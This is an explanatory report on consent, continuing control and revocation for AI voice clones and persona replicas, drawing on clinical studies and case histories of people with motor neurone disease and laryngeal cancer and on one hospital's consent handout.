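# Consent, control and revocation for AI replicas of a person's voice and persona

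## What a replica of a voice or persona is and how one is made

An AI replica of a person is a reusable computer system that speaks, writes or answers as one identifiable individual. One kind, the voice clone, is a speech model that reads any text aloud in the person's voice. Another, the persona replica, composes new words as that person, with or without the voice. Much of the early work on personal synthetic voices served patients who were losing their speech, and the clinics and charities that supported them had to work out how a person consents to being copied and keeps control of the copy. Companies now sell the same technology to lecturers, narrators and families who want to keep something of a relative after death.

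Della Larsen, a retired kindergarten teacher, learned in April 2023 that she had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), usually called motor neurone disease (MND) in Britain. The disease gradually removes control of movement and often of speech. Larsen wanted her future grandchildren to hear her, so she recorded herself reading 30 children's books. Each book now carries a QR code that opens the recording, according to *Della Larsen records her voice to create memories for her family*, a page by ElevenLabs, the company whose software produces her synthetic voice. In an appeal for the ALS Therapy Development Institute, Larsen described the readings as part of "leaving a legacy". Good Morning America reported that she also banked her voice, which means she recorded speech so that a provider could build a synthetic version of her voice. When the institute later gave her an award, she accepted it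 through a speech device, which speaks text that its user types or selects.

Recordings like Larsen's can be used in three kinds of system, which differ for consent mainly in who chooses the words. When she recorded the books, Larsen chose what to read and how to read it, and a grandchild can choose only when to play them. On her speech device, a voice clone reads what she enters, so she chooses the words as she speaks. The clone would also read text entered by anyone else, so consent also involves who has access to the keyboard.

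Nobody has reported a persona replica of Larsen. To make one, a provider would have a language model write answers to questions and a replica of her voice speak them. A grandchild could then ask whether she had liked the sea and get an answer that Larsen never recorded, typed or saw. She would have chosen only the material she handed over.

### Message banking and voice banking

Clinicians use the term message banking for recording whole phrases in a person's natural voice, to be played back later exactly as spoken. The examples in the MND Association's *7D Voice banking and message banking* (2026) include calling a pet over, laughing and saying "I love you", which depend mostly on tone for their meaning. In Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Voice Banking & Message Banking*, John Costello of Boston Children's Hospital, whose clinic has its own message banking protocol, adds personally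 meaningful sounds and stories. Message banking is limited to what the person thought to record, whereas voice banking produces a clone that can read new text.

Voice banking and message banking complement each other, and a speech device can normally hold both. Britain's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists advises its members to discuss them together. Some people bank messages in languages that the voice banking software does not cover, according to the college's *Voice banking*.

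RCSLT's *Supporting people with voice banking and message banking* describes a patient named Rosie who turned down voice banking on principle, because a synthetic voice would be "another robotic voice" that represented nothing about her. She did record many messages for her family, more than 30 minutes in all. That was enough audio to build a synthetic voice later if she changed her mind, but also enough for someone to build one without her agreement. A sound file doesn't show which uses the speaker refused, so a refusal like Rosie's protects her only if someone writes it down and keeps it with the recordings.

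### How a voice clone is built

Older voice banking systems had to derive the voice largely from one speaker's recordings, so the patient read a set list of sentences that covered the sounds of the language. In 2020 the RCSLT put the usual list at 350 to 1,600 phrases, and one patient, Tony, needed about three weeks to finish his. These services are still offered, and the MND Association gives a range of 50 to 3,000 sentences, depending on the provider.

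Current systems require far less work from the patient. Developers first train a general speech model on recordings of many people so that it learns how text relates to sound. *PilotTTS* (2026) used about 200,000 hours of speech, or close to 23 years of continuous talk, which is less than several competing systems used. A second component, the speaker encoder, then converts a short sample of the new person's speech into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the voice's distinctive features. When the user types a sentence, the speech model generates audio from the text and the embedding. A new voice can be ready almost immediately because the general model doesn't change.

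A variant called continuation cloning gives the model the sample and its transcript, and the model generates new speech as though the same speaker had kept talking. In the English tests in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), this raised the likeness score slightly, from 0.700 to 0.715, and the rate of wrong words from 1.49 to 1.68 per cent.

Such likeness scores come from the embeddings. If **a** is the embedding of the real voice and **b** that of the clone, their cosine similarity is

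(**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *PilotTTS* reached 0.815 in English and 0.862 in Chinese. The number depends on the encoder that computes it, so it is a better guide to differences within one set of tests than to a ranking of rival products. Nor can it settle whether a daughter would recognise her mother.

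Cloning a voice takes very little audio. In the listening tests in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), people rated the likeness of clones at 3.87 with two-second samples and 4.03 with eight-second samples, each with a margin of about 0.1. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, gained more from longer samples, with similarity rising from 0.56 with five seconds of speech to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. Its instant mode failed beyond that length, getting nearly half the characters wrong with a 60-second sample. Background noise only 12 decibels below the speech also made the model skip between 29 and 49 per cent of the words.

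When more speech is available, a developer can instead fine-tune the general model, which means training it further on that one person's recordings, to get closer to an unusual accent or manner of speaking. Commercial services also accept long samples. In *How AI Gave Me My Voice Back*, Allen Braude, a Toronto communications manager with ALS, recounts gathering old presentations and festival interviews, which a friend cut into a 48-minute file. ElevenLabs returned a clone 48 hours later.

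Sarah Ezekiel, a Londoner, lost her speech to motor neurone disease (MND) in 2000. The only usable recording of her voice was eight seconds from a home video with a television blaring over her. BBC's *MND left her without a voice* describes how Simon Poole of Smartbox, an assistive technology company that had asked her for an hour of audio, cloned her voice from that clip. His first attempt sounded thin and slightly American. He then used a second program, trained on thousands of voices, to fill the gaps and predict her intonation. An old friend of Ezekiel's was impressed by how real the result sounded. Ezekiel was delighted, but she had also said that she could no longer really remember her voice, and her children had never known it. When little of a person's speech has been recorded, more of the clone comes from other people's voices, and fewer listeners may be able to judge how closely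 it matches the original.

The source recordings also shape the delivery. Braude types every word he speaks, yet his clone inserts "um" on its own, especially in explanations, and often sounds upbeat because he was upbeat in the old recordings. He likes these small additions, but they mean that even the user of a voice clone does not choose quite every word, and users have less control over tone than over wording. The RCSLT warns patients that a banked voice cannot change its tone to convey anger or irony. Ezekiel uses a much newer system, and her family say they can now hear when she is happy, sad or angry. If a recording is made after the disease has affected the voice, the clone reproduces the slurring, although some providers now blend in other voices to repair it.

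### How a persona replica is built

A persona replica usually gets its words from a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to plausibly continue whatever text it receives. Builders make the model write like a particular person through prompting, retrieval or further training, often in combination.

Prompting is the cheapest way to build a replica of a persona. The builder writes a description of the person, some facts and a few sample messages into the instructions that the model receives with every question. Only a limited amount of text fits, so a builder with more material may use retrieval. The builder puts letters, messages and interview transcripts into a searchable archive, and software finds the passages closest to each question and gives them to the model along with it. Further training on the person's own writing adjusts the model's internal numbers,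 which shifts its phrasing towards theirs in every answer.

These methods differ in source grounding, the link between what a replica says and something the person really said or wrote. With retrieval, a provider can display the letter an answer is based on. After further training, the provider has no single passage to display, because the influence of the writing is spread throughout the model. With any of these methods, the model will usually answer even when the person left nothing relevant to the question. Suppose a grandchild asks an imagined replica of Larsen whether to quit a job. Her 30 children's books don't address that, but a language model can still produce a fluent reply and a voice clone can read it out in her voice. The general model would supply the advice, much as it filled the gaps in Ezekiel's tape.

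The company Eternos replicated both the voice and the persona of a man named Bommer, who was preparing for his death. According to Fortune (2024), customers speak 300 phrases, and a two-day computing process captures their voice. They can then answer questions about their lives, political views and personality. The replica's replies come from the company's own model and language models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The set-up cost was $15,000.

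Some products for remembering the dead don't create a persona replica. Researchers writing for King's College London uploaded their own messages and voice notes to several services and found that some are searchable archives of stories the person recorded, while others generate new conversation in the person's style. These archives are closer to message banking than to persona replicas, even when a company markets both as ways to talk to the dead.

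VoxAI, a communication system from the Scott-Morgan Foundation, a British disability charity, falls between a voice clone and a persona replica. It processes the conversation around a user who cannot speak, offers three possible answers, and speaks the chosen one in the user's own voice. Leah Stavenhagen, a former consultant with ALS, has tested a version trained on a book she wrote and 30 interviews in English and French, according to Computer Weekly's *How digital twins are helping people with motor neurone disease speak*. ("Trained" could mean any of the three methods here.) The foundation cautions in its *AI Bill of Rights* (2026) that picking a sentence does not establish why the user picked it, since they may have meant exactly that or may have been too tired to correct it.

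### The people involved

In clinical use, the represented person, whose voice or persona the system copies, is usually also the user who operates it, but they can be two different people. Brian lost his larynx to cancer before he could record anything, so his cousin Bill offered his own voice. According to the RCSLT, the two men had sounded so alike that callers mixed them up. Brian became the user and Bill the represented person. The speech therapist visited Bill separately to make sure that his decision was informed and reasoned. Bill agreed partly because he and Brian seldom met, so he would rarely have to hear "himself".

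The therapist is the clinician who explains the options and may help with the recording. The provider builds, stores or runs the replica, and is often several companies. VoxAI, for example, gets its avatar from D-ID, its voice cloning from ElevenLabs and its eye-tracking from Irisbond. A custodian is someone named to manage the replica when the represented person cannot. Listeners are everyone who hears the replica, and they may need to know whose words they are hearing.

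Relatives are involved at nearly every stage, from finding old tapes and operating the computer to living with the finished voice. ALS News Today's *An AI voice can improve quality of life for people with ALS* describes a wife who obtained recordings of her husband from his former employer, then had to give the provider proof of her identity and a doctor's statement that his speech was unintelligible. She wrote that she listened to the finished voice for hours. Relatives can want a replica more than the patient does. The RCSLT cites interviews with two users of banked voices that suggested this. The evidence is thin, but it is reason enough for a clinician to ask the patient directly whether they want one.

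### Consent, control and revocation

Informed consent, as medicine and research ethics use the term, has four parts. Disclosure means that someone has told the person what matters to the decision. For a voice clone or avatar, the Scott-Morgan Foundation says this includes how others will use it, who can get access, what records the provider keeps and how to withdraw permission. Understanding means that the person has taken this in, not just heard it. Research by Cave and Bloch, summarised by the RCSLT, found that few people with MND knew how a banked voice works in a speech device, and this was true both of those who had chosen to bank their voice and of those who had declined.

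Voluntariness means that nobody has forced or unduly pressured the person into the decision. A patient who must accept reuse of her voice in advertising to get a working speech device has no real choice about the advertising. Mental capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate a choice, at the time the decision is made. Someone who can answer only with slow or erratic eye movements may have full capacity but no quick way to show it.

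Consent determines what others may do. Continuing control is the practical ability to direct, correct or stop the replica while it runs, and a person can lose it while their consent is still in force. Braude has control because he types each sentence. If someone else took over his phone, he would lose control even though the permission he gave ElevenLabs would be unchanged. Revocation withdraws all or part of an earlier permission, but it may come too late to affect audio that other people have already copied.

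A person can revoke part of their consent only if the original permissions were separate. The foundation requires separate permission for keeping a recording, playing it at a memorial, using it for research, and generating new sentences in the voice. Under those terms, Larsen could leave the 30 books to her grandchildren permanently, withdraw the clone from her speech device, and refuse a persona replica altogether.

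## Deciding whether and when to record a voice

A voice clone copies the voice as it is when recorded, so people who expect to lose their speech do best to record before it changes. People with motor neurone disease (MND) may have little time to do this. Cave and Bloch (2020), in *Voice banking in MND*, cite estimates that 80 to 95 per cent of people with the disease become unable to communicate their daily needs by talking, and that for some the decline begins as soon as six months after diagnosis. A speech therapist who waits for the patient to raise the subject may therefore wait too long, but raising it immediately means asking somebody who can still talk normally to imagine not talking at all.

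*Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025) describes why both a patient and his speech pathologist found voice banking hard to face. Ian Barry, an Australian film and television director, first slurred his words in 2008 and learned in 2015 that he had a slowly progressing form of MND. He hid it from most colleagues for years, persuaded himself that his voice would last, and did not bank it until 2024. Sarah El-Wahsh, his speech pathologist, admits that early in her career she was nervous about mentioning voice banking because she feared she would not know how to respond if a patient became upset. Doctors also refer many patients to her only after their speech has changed. Barry thinks early referral should come with counselling, because a patient can have all the information and still not be ready to accept it.

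Even people who aren't reluctant may record late, because their diagnosis took a long time or they hadn't heard of voice cloning. Braude waited a year and a half for his diagnosis and first heard about voice cloning two months after that, at a hospital consultation in Massachusetts. By then people could understand him only if he spoke very slowly.

### Voice banking as insurance

Jen Benson, a British speech and language therapist, tells patients that voice banking is like an insurance policy. In the MND Association podcast episode *Preserving your voice*, she credits the comparison to one of her patients and recommends recording even while doctors are still working out the diagnosis. "You have nothing to lose," she says. Providers let people record for free, the association pays for the download of the finished voice, and nobody has to use it.

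The comparison with insurance is sound because someone who records and never needs the clone has lost only a little time, whereas someone who loses their speech without having recorded it has to hope that old recordings turn up. The argument is weaker the longer recording takes. About ten years ago Benson needed five or six hours of a patient's speech. Some providers now accept 30 seconds, although 20 to 30 minutes may give a better voice. When Cave and Bloch interviewed patients in 2018 and 2019, the phrase lists were still so long that even people with a volunteer to help took three months on average. One man with MND told them that banking wasn't worth the effort for the time he had left to live, which is a reasonable way to judge an offer of insurance.

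But "insurance" understates what the patient is making. An insurance policy does nothing until something goes wrong, whereas a voice clone works from the day the provider builds it, for anyone who has access, and it can fool people. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was an AI clone of the same speaker, the median participant answered yes in 83 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent for two real clips of one speaker and 11 per cent for two different people with similar voices. One of the men Cave and Bloch interviewed had a bank that identified customers by voice, so he went ahead with voice banking and then switched off voice access to his account.

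Benson's most practical advice, which avoids part of the problem, is to start by making some recordings about anything at all, on a phone if need be. Someone who records a few stories has the raw material for a clone without having to order one or imagine being unable to speak. They can leave the harder decision about whether to order a clone until they feel able to make it, provided they keep the files safe.

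### What patients expect and how many take up the offer

Cave and Bloch interviewed 12 people with MND, nine who had decided to bank their voice and three who had decided against it, along with eight spouses and one daughter. The patients were on average five months past diagnosis and all still talked, so the interviews record hopes and fears about a clone that none of them had yet had to rely on.

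Those who chose to bank their voices hoped that friends, children and colleagues would still recognise them and that strangers would treat them as individuals. One man imagined the shock of hearing a work contact he met only every few months suddenly sound like George Clooney. Others valued the act of recording for its own sake. A woman who knew she would lose her voice said, "this I can fight back on." Cave and Bloch suggest that recording may do patients good as a hopeful activity, whatever happens to the clone. That is plausible, and it would make a patient's enthusiasm for recording weak evidence that they understand what they will get. Only a few mentioned how slow it is to talk through a speech device. One of them, who had banked his voice, expected to be "semi-detached" from conversations and was thinking of learning to touch-type.

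The sample leans towards people who favoured voice banking. Cave and Bloch recruited through the MND Association, where Cave had led the national voice banking project for two years, and they had great difficulty finding anyone who had declined it.

Case notes give a less selective picture. Judge and Hayton (2022), in *Voice Banking for Individuals living with MND*, reviewed the records of 62 people with MND who were under the care of neurological services in Sheffield in 2018 and 2019. Although the city had run a dedicated voice banking service since 2016, voice banking did not appear in the notes of 36 people (58 per cent). Therapists had offered it to 24 people, seven of whom declined. Sixteen people attempted it and 15 finished. Six of those 15 were using the clone to speak, and the other nine could still talk well enough without it.

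On these figures, uptake was low far more because clients were not offered voice banking than because they refused it. Judge and Hayton caution that therapists may have discussed it without writing it down. This matters for consent because, without a note, a later clinician cannot tell whether a patient refused or was never asked. For two more clients, the therapist had written that voice banking was not appropriate, but the notes did not mention any discussion with the client. Slurred speech may have been the reason, in which case the therapist made a decision that the client could have made after hearing what was possible.

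The Sheffield service used software that required clients to record 1,600 sentences. Half of those who finished did so within 14 weeks, but the slowest took 65. One client deteriorated too quickly to complete the recordings.

### Life with a banked voice

There is much less evidence from people who have lived with a clone. The Sheffield team sent a questionnaire to the 15 clients who had completed a voice, and seven replied. All seven would do it again, although one found the voice "a bit electronic" and was disappointed by its pronunciation. Another wrote about what would happen "if I lose my speech", so at least one respondent was judging a voice they did not yet need. None of the six clients who used a clone on a device had stopped using it.

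Barry has used two clones of his voice. He recorded 50 set phrases and some of his own for the first, and the software faithfully reproduced his slow, blurred speech. Each playback deepened his sense of loss, and he wondered whether to carry on. In 2025 El-Wahsh helped him make a second clone from a recording that predated his illness. That May he used it to deliver an eight-minute statement to a parliamentary inquiry in the voice he had at about 40. He no longer had to avoid long words, and he noticed that the minister was much less likely to interrupt. This is a single case, which Barry recounted jointly with his therapist, and he got the software free. But because he tried both clones, his account separates the effect of having a clone from the effect of which voice it copies.

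Braude typed his wedding vows and a speech to 55 dinner guests in advance, and his clone spoke them. He does the same for presentations at work. Conversation is harder, because by the time he has typed a reply the others have moved on. Every day he leaves unsaid things he would once have said, and at noisy parties he can often only nod or give a thumbs up. Braude, who used to talk constantly, says he has become much quieter. The people in Cave and Bloch's interviews hoped that a clone would keep them connected to friends and colleagues. For Barry and Braude, a clone has done this well when they could write in advance, but less well in fast conversation.

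A study in the Australian state of Victoria could fill some of the gaps. According to its entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR), *Investigating Acceptability and Usage of Voice Banking* (2024), researchers at La Trobe University planned to interview 15 people who had banked their voices, together with their carers. Five would still be talking, five would be using the clone on a device, and five would have slurred speech and a banked voice that they chose not to use. The earlier studies included nobody from the last group. The researchers have posted no results, but they cite an unpublished 2023 survey in which 26 per cent of people with banked voices were dissatisfied with them.

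Other people are missing from the research too. Cave and Bloch excluded anyone whose capacity to consent was in doubt, and the Australian study excluded people who also had frontotemporal dementia, which can accompany MND and alter judgement and behaviour. Nobody interviewed the Sheffield clients whose notes never mention voice banking. Barry and Braude both had good recordings of themselves from their jobs, but El-Wahsh warns that some of her patients have none.

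### When surgery sets the date

People with cancer of the larynx may know the exact day they will lose their natural voice. Surgeons usually remove the larynx within two to six weeks of the diagnosis, and the patient cannot speak for at least a week afterwards. In 2015 and 2016, Repova, Zabrodsky and colleagues invited 61 patients in Prague to bank their voices (*Text-to-speech synthesis as an alternative communication means after total laryngectomy*, 2021). None of them still had a normal voice. The team judged 31 unsuitable because their voices were too poor or they did not cooperate well enough. Of the 30 suitable patients, 18 recorded enough speech for a clone, between 210 and 1,400 sentences each. Seven began to use their clones soon after the operation, and six were still using them when the team wrote up its results.

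Sheffield and Prague each ended up with six users from about 60 patients, but for different reasons. In Sheffield, most of the people without a clone had no record of being offered one, and those who had a clone but did not use it could still talk. The Prague team approached everybody, but 11 of its 18 patients with clones also received a voice prosthesis, a valve that lets air from the lungs into the throat so that the patient can speak aloud again. Patients used the clone most in the first week and less as the prostheses began to work. One patient who kept using his clone, a university lecturer, has it read his prepared text and answers students' questions with the prosthesis. Low long-term use may only mean that people found a quicker way to talk, and a clone that someone needs for two weeks can still be worth making.

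Repova and colleagues also report that the clone improved patients' quality of life, but their data cannot establish that. More than a quarter of the answers to the main quality-of-life questions were missing, and patients who relied on a prosthesis instead of the clone also improved.

The older recording methods could take up much of a patient's remaining time. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System* (Szklanny and Lachowicz, 2022) describes a Polish patient whose operation was only days away when someone close to them sought help. The patient read 2,150 sentences at home in two two-hour sessions and finished a few hours before the transfer to hospital.

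Newer systems remove that burden. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* (Dange, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 34 people in Bengaluru who each recorded about 30 to 60 seconds of speech before surgeons removed half or more of their tongues. Eight of the recordings were unusable. The other 26 patients heard their voice clones at the first follow-up after surgery and rated them on a five-point scale. They gave an average of 4.5 for whether the voice was recognisably theirs, but only about 2.5 for whether they could listen to it comfortably and without distress. Only two patients rated comfort above the midpoint. Relatives rated the clones roughly half a point higher than the patients did for naturalness, likeness, comfort and willingness to use them.

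The questionnaire is new and unvalidated, and the team did not test the clones in everyday conversation. Still, the gap between the two averages is wide. A patient can accept a clone as their own voice and still find it painful to hear, and a relative beside them may not notice. Shorter recordings take less of the patient's time, but they don't prepare anyone to hear the clone for the first time.

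### Recording a voice that has already changed

Clinicians disagree about whether to bank a voice that is already slurred. One woman told Cave and Bloch that two therapists at her local hospital had made it clear that voice banking would not work for her. A third listened to her and encouraged her to go ahead.

Hyppa-Martin and colleagues, whose work Dange and colleagues cite, ran a large listening test that bears on this disagreement. They played 831 adults clones of two people with ALS, one whose speech was mildly slurred when recorded and one whose speech was moderately slurred. The clones were made with two methods that were in common clinical use. Waveform concatenation joins fragments of the person's recordings. Statistical parametric synthesis uses a model, here a deep neural network, to predict the acoustic features of each sentence and then generates the sound from them. Listeners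 found the neural voices more natural and easier to understand, and preferred them.

They also found the clone of the moderately slurred speaker easier to understand than the clone of the mildly slurred one. There was only one speaker at each level, so other differences between the two voices may explain this. Nobody should put off recording because of this result, but it is a reason not to tell patients that slurring alone makes voice banking pointless. The Polish patient's voice was hoarse from cancer, yet 25 experts gave the clone 69 points out of 100 for quality, compared with 64 for one made from a professional speaker's recordings of the same sentences. Both studies used older methods than the cloning from short samples that Barry tried, so their scores are a poor guide to current products.

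The more intelligible voice may not be the one a person wants. Barry chose his earlier voice without hesitation, but others might reasonably prefer their present one. A partner or child who arrived after the illness began may know only that voice, as with Sarah Ezekiel's children, and a fluent voice from 20 years ago can mislead strangers about how easily the speaker communicates. No study has followed people who made this choice. Since some systems now need so little audio, a therapist could have one clone made from old recordings and another from the present voice, and let the patient listen to both before choosing.

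### Identity and the reasons to refuse

Leuenberger (2025), in *The Role of the Voice for Identity*, argues that the voice is tied to several dimensions of a person's identity and that cloning can affect them. Leuenberger treats this as a risk separate from fraud, blackmail and economic harm. Accounts from patients and relatives support the idea that a voice matters for more than one reason. One of Cave and Bloch's interviewees wanted other people to know it was him speaking. Another wanted to keep "something of me" while the disease took the rest. Benson points out that a voice also carries a person's home region, community and family. *When voices can be cloned* summarises research in which people who use speech devices judged AI voices partly by whether the voices represented their language and culture and whether they recognised themselves in them.

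Identity alone cannot settle the decision, because people who refused voice banking appealed to it, as did people who chose it. One woman in Cave and Bloch's study wanted neither a synthetic voice nor her voice as it now was. A man thought a computer could never give his sentences his own inflection or meaning. He might think differently after hearing a recent clone, so a therapist should play him one. Better quality would not resolve the woman's objection, at least to the voice being synthetic, and the therapist should not try to change her mind.

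Another woman said she "didn't want to think about that yet" and would rather make videos for her family. Cave and Bloch wonder whether anyone had properly explained to her the difference between a video legacy and a voice for a speech device. Perhaps no one had, but she also said that a video was "better than just voice", which is a sensible preference about how she wanted her family to remember her.

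Some people are content with a generic voice. In Prague, 18 patients recorded their own voices, and another 14 wanted to communicate through an anonymous stock voice. A drawback of stock voices is that many people share them, but Colin Portnuff, an engineer with MND quoted in *Making my voice and owning its future*, found after a while that he was beginning to identify with his. A patient who turns down voice banking can therefore still come to identify with a stock voice, and clinicians need not present refusal as the loss of an identity.

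### Offers that come too late, press too hard or promise too much

An offer of ordinary voice banking comes too late if the patient no longer likes the voice they would be recording, as happened to Barry. It can also come too late for the patient to learn the speech device easily. A listener wrote to the MND Association's podcast about her father, who had banked his voice and had it as an app on his tablet. Nobody had shown him how to use it, and he had since lost the use of his hands. Benson replied that he could still operate it with his eyes, his head or a switch. Learning would have been easier while he could still type. The RCSLT recommends voice banking to people who are able to use a high-technology speech device, so a therapist who suggests voice banking should discuss the device in the same conversation.

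Pressure is harder to see, because it usually comes from people who mean well. The relatives in Cave and Bloch's study said they would support whatever the patient decided, and one couple had explained to their 15-year-old son why his father would not bank his voice. Another wife, speaking of her children, said "we want as much of you left as possible." A husband who hears that may find it hard to say no. A therapist can ask the patient alone, and can treat "not yet" as an answer, write it down and agree when to ask again. If the patient has just explained what they would lose, it would be wrong to keep insisting that there is no downside.

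Suppliers have done much of the overpromising. In 2019 VocaliD told customers that its product "allows you to speak as yourself", and Acapela offered to keep "this essential part of your identity". Cave and Bloch found that few companies made clear that the clone would speak only through a device, and only as fast as the user could type. In Sheffield the therapist told clients to expect a version of their voice and played them the cloned voices of other people with MND before they decided. Cave and Bloch recommend demonstrating a speech device as well. If the patient and family still cannot describe an ordinary conversation with the clone, the explanation has not worked, however keen they are to start. The wife who wanted as much of her husband left as possible also told the researchers that the couple were committing themselves "without knowing anything about what benefits it will have".

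## Asking for informed consent and writing down its terms

After a therapist has played cloned voices to a patient and demonstrated a speech device, the patient still has to decide who else may use the clone, for what and until when, and somebody has to write the answers down. The ALS communication programme that John Costello directs at Boston Children's Hospital has a written procedure for this. The hospital's *Guiding Principles on Voice Cloning and Integration into Augmentative Communication Technologies*, now in a fourth version dated January 2026, applies to therapists and all other staff who help to put a clone on a speech device. Staff who ignore it face disciplinary action, but the hospital has no such power over the patient's relatives or the company that stores the clone.

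### The consent discussion

Staff at Boston Children's Hospital must explain the risks and benefits of a clone and discuss who owns the data, which uses the patient allows and what should happen to the clone after the patient dies. The patient decides who can access the clone and how they may use it. The clinic installs a clone only on equipment that the patient owns and controls, with a narrow exception for borrowed devices.

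The hospital sets no script, so each therapist decides how much to explain. The MND Association's *Voice banking for motor neurone disease*, a sheet for professionals, asks them to set realistic expectations, since some people bank a voice and then don't use it because hearing it upsets them or because they had expected more. Boston College's *Figure of Speech*, a profile of Costello, notes that a cloned voice needs internet access, while message banking and older voice banking work offline. A patient who plans to depend on a clone should know this and keep another voice on the device.

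Costello showed the same writer how cloning works by cloning the writer's voice. The demonstration is persuasive, but doing it with a patient would create a clone before the patient had decided anything about it. The RCSLT recommends that therapists demonstrate with their own banked voices, which avoids this problem.

### What the ten considerations settle

The Boston clinic gives patients a handout with ten things to consider and comments from earlier patients and families about legacy. Patients can add to the list and change their answers at any time.

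| Consideration | What the patient decides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary custodian | Who manages the clone if the patient cannot | Who takes over if the custodian dies or steps down |
| 2. Access rights | Which relatives, carers or partners can reach the clone, and whether this differs between incapacity and death | How anyone will keep other people out |
| 3. Usage permissions | Whether others may create new speech or only play existing messages | Which subjects and audiences are off limits |
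| 4. Discontinuation | Whether to deactivate the account at incapacity or death, and when to delete it for good | Who tells the provider, and who decides that incapacity has begun |
| 5. Posthumous use | Whether the clone may speak after death, for instance at a memorial, or must stop | How long a permission to use it lasts |
| 6. Message management | Whether people may replay old messages or make new ones | What happens to copies that people have already saved |
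| 7. Transferability | Whether the clone may move to another device or owner, and on what conditions | Whether the provider will allow the transfer |
| 8. Documentation | Which decisions to send through the hospital's email portal for the medical record | Whether the patient wrote the message alone |
| 9. Review | How often to go over the answers, with clinic visits as the suggested occasion | Which events call for an earlier review |
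| 10. Third-party agreements | Whether the provider's terms, privacy policy and data use are acceptable | What to do if they are not |

The hospital wrote the handout for "incapacitation or death", although a patient may use the clone for years before either. The guiding principles also give patients control while they are alive, but none of the ten items prompts them to decide whether, for example, a wife may type a reply for her husband at dinner. A therapist using the handout should add that question.

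A hospital cannot fully guarantee the first item. The handout describes the custodian as someone with the "legal right" to manage the clone, but a note in a medical record may not be enough to create that right. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and Britain, forbid account holders to let anyone else use their login. A custodian who signed in with the patient's password would therefore break these terms, even if the patient had agreed to it. The terms also allow an authorised person to use the service on someone else's behalf, so there may be a permitted way for a custodian to manage the clone. The patient should ask the company about this while they can still set it up themselves.

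The tenth item leaves the patient with the most work. They must read three legal documents and check that these match their wishes, but they cannot change them. Clinic staff could read the documents once for all their patients and hand out a short summary that gives the date of the version they read.

### Who, how and for how long

The handout also has gaps in what it says about who may use the voice, how they may use it, and for how long. It covers use by family, carers and partners well, but it doesn't mention the provider until the last item and omits employers, which could matter to someone who is still working. If a user registers with a business email address, ElevenLabs may treat the business as in charge of the account's personal data and follow its instructions about the account, so a patient should register with a personal address.

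The handout distinguishes between letting others use the voice for pre-recorded messages and for "simulating novel conversation". The second phrase could cover both a relative typing words for the voice clone to speak and a persona replica holding a conversation. Someone might allow the former but strongly object to the latter, so the consent record needs a separate line for each.

The handout deals with duration mainly through deactivation and deletion, and doesn't prompt patients to put an end date on a relative's permission. It also treats the clone as one thing, when at least three things can each last for a different time: the source recordings, the clone made from them, and the audio that people generate with it. *Voice Cloning Using AI vs Traditional Audio Recording for Prerecorded Courses*, a trial in which a medical teacher cloned his own voice, reports that ElevenLabs keeps raw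 voice data for up to three years after the user's last interaction, unless the user asks for deletion. A patient who writes "delete my clone" should also state what they want done with the recordings.

### When to review the answers

Boston Children's Hospital requires staff to review the consent documents annually or after a significant change in the patient's health. The review after a change in health matters more because a patient's speech may fail before the first annual review, but the hospital does not define a significant change. It would be sensible to review the documents when a patient starts to rely on the speech device, loses the use of their hands, or shows signs of altered thinking.

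The handout also mentions relationships, which matter because a patient may since have separated from the wife he named as custodian, even if his health has not changed.

Another trigger, missing from the Boston list, is a change by the provider. Outside Europe, ElevenLabs can amend its terms with immediate effect, give notice only by updating the date at the top, and count continued use as acceptance. A user who disagrees must stop using the service at once, which is a lot to require of someone who uses it to speak. The July 2024 version of ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024) gave most European and British users 30 days' notice of changes with a material legal effect, and German users at least six weeks. Software updates can also take away things a user values. In *Making my voice and owning its future*, a speech device user describes an update that reset his predictive text, so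 the device no longer offered "Emma" after "I love you", as it had learned to do.

In a review, the therapist can read the earlier answers back and ask which ones the patient would now change, starting with the undecided items. The hospital does not report how many patients complete the handout or later change their minds, so it is too early to judge how well the reviews work.

### Broad, itemised and renewed consent

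Biobanks store tissue samples and health data for studies that nobody has planned yet, and medical researchers have argued for years about how many questions to ask donors. Wiertz and Boldt (2022) compare the main options in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*. With broad consent, a donor agrees once to many future studies and learns only their general aims and rules. With tiered consent, the donor answers several questions and can accept some kinds of research and refuse others. Dynamic consent uses an online platform to keep donors informed, and in its strictest form researchers must ask for consent again before each study.

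Broad consent for a voice clone might read "my family may use my voice as they see fit". An exhausted patient can manage one question, and some people do trust their families that far. Mikkelsen and colleagues, whose argument Wiertz and Boldt discuss, defend broad consent for biobanks by arguing that the main danger is a leak of information, which depends more on the biobank's security than on any particular study. Wiertz and Boldt object that people may also care which research they support. The defence is weaker still for voices, because much of the danger lies in what the clone is used to say. A secure server doesn't prevent a clone that reads bedtime stories from also being used to telephone a bank.

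Itemised consent, the equivalent of the tiered model, lets a patient accept the story and refuse the telephone call. The Boston handout works this way. Itemising takes longer, and it can produce a thorough-looking record of choices the patient barely considered. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, argue that giving research participants more information does not ensure that they understand more, and that respecting their autonomy does not require others to act on every choice regardless of whether they understood it. They cite studies in which participants often could not report what researchers had told them beforehand. A therapist can guard against this by asking the patient to explain, in their own words, what a "yes" would allow for each of the two or three riskiest permissions.

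Asking for consent to each new use gives donors the closest control, but it takes the most effort. Donors who get the same kind of request again and again may stop reading and agree out of habit, which Wiertz and Boldt discuss as consent fatigue. For somebody who spells with their eyes, answering each request is also physically tiring. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* adds that an online platform makes repeated requests take less effort but doesn't remove the other objections to them. Donors also don't necessarily want to be asked each time. Bruns and Winkler cite a study of German cancer patients in which most preferred broad consent, and consent for each study had the lowest acceptance of all the models.

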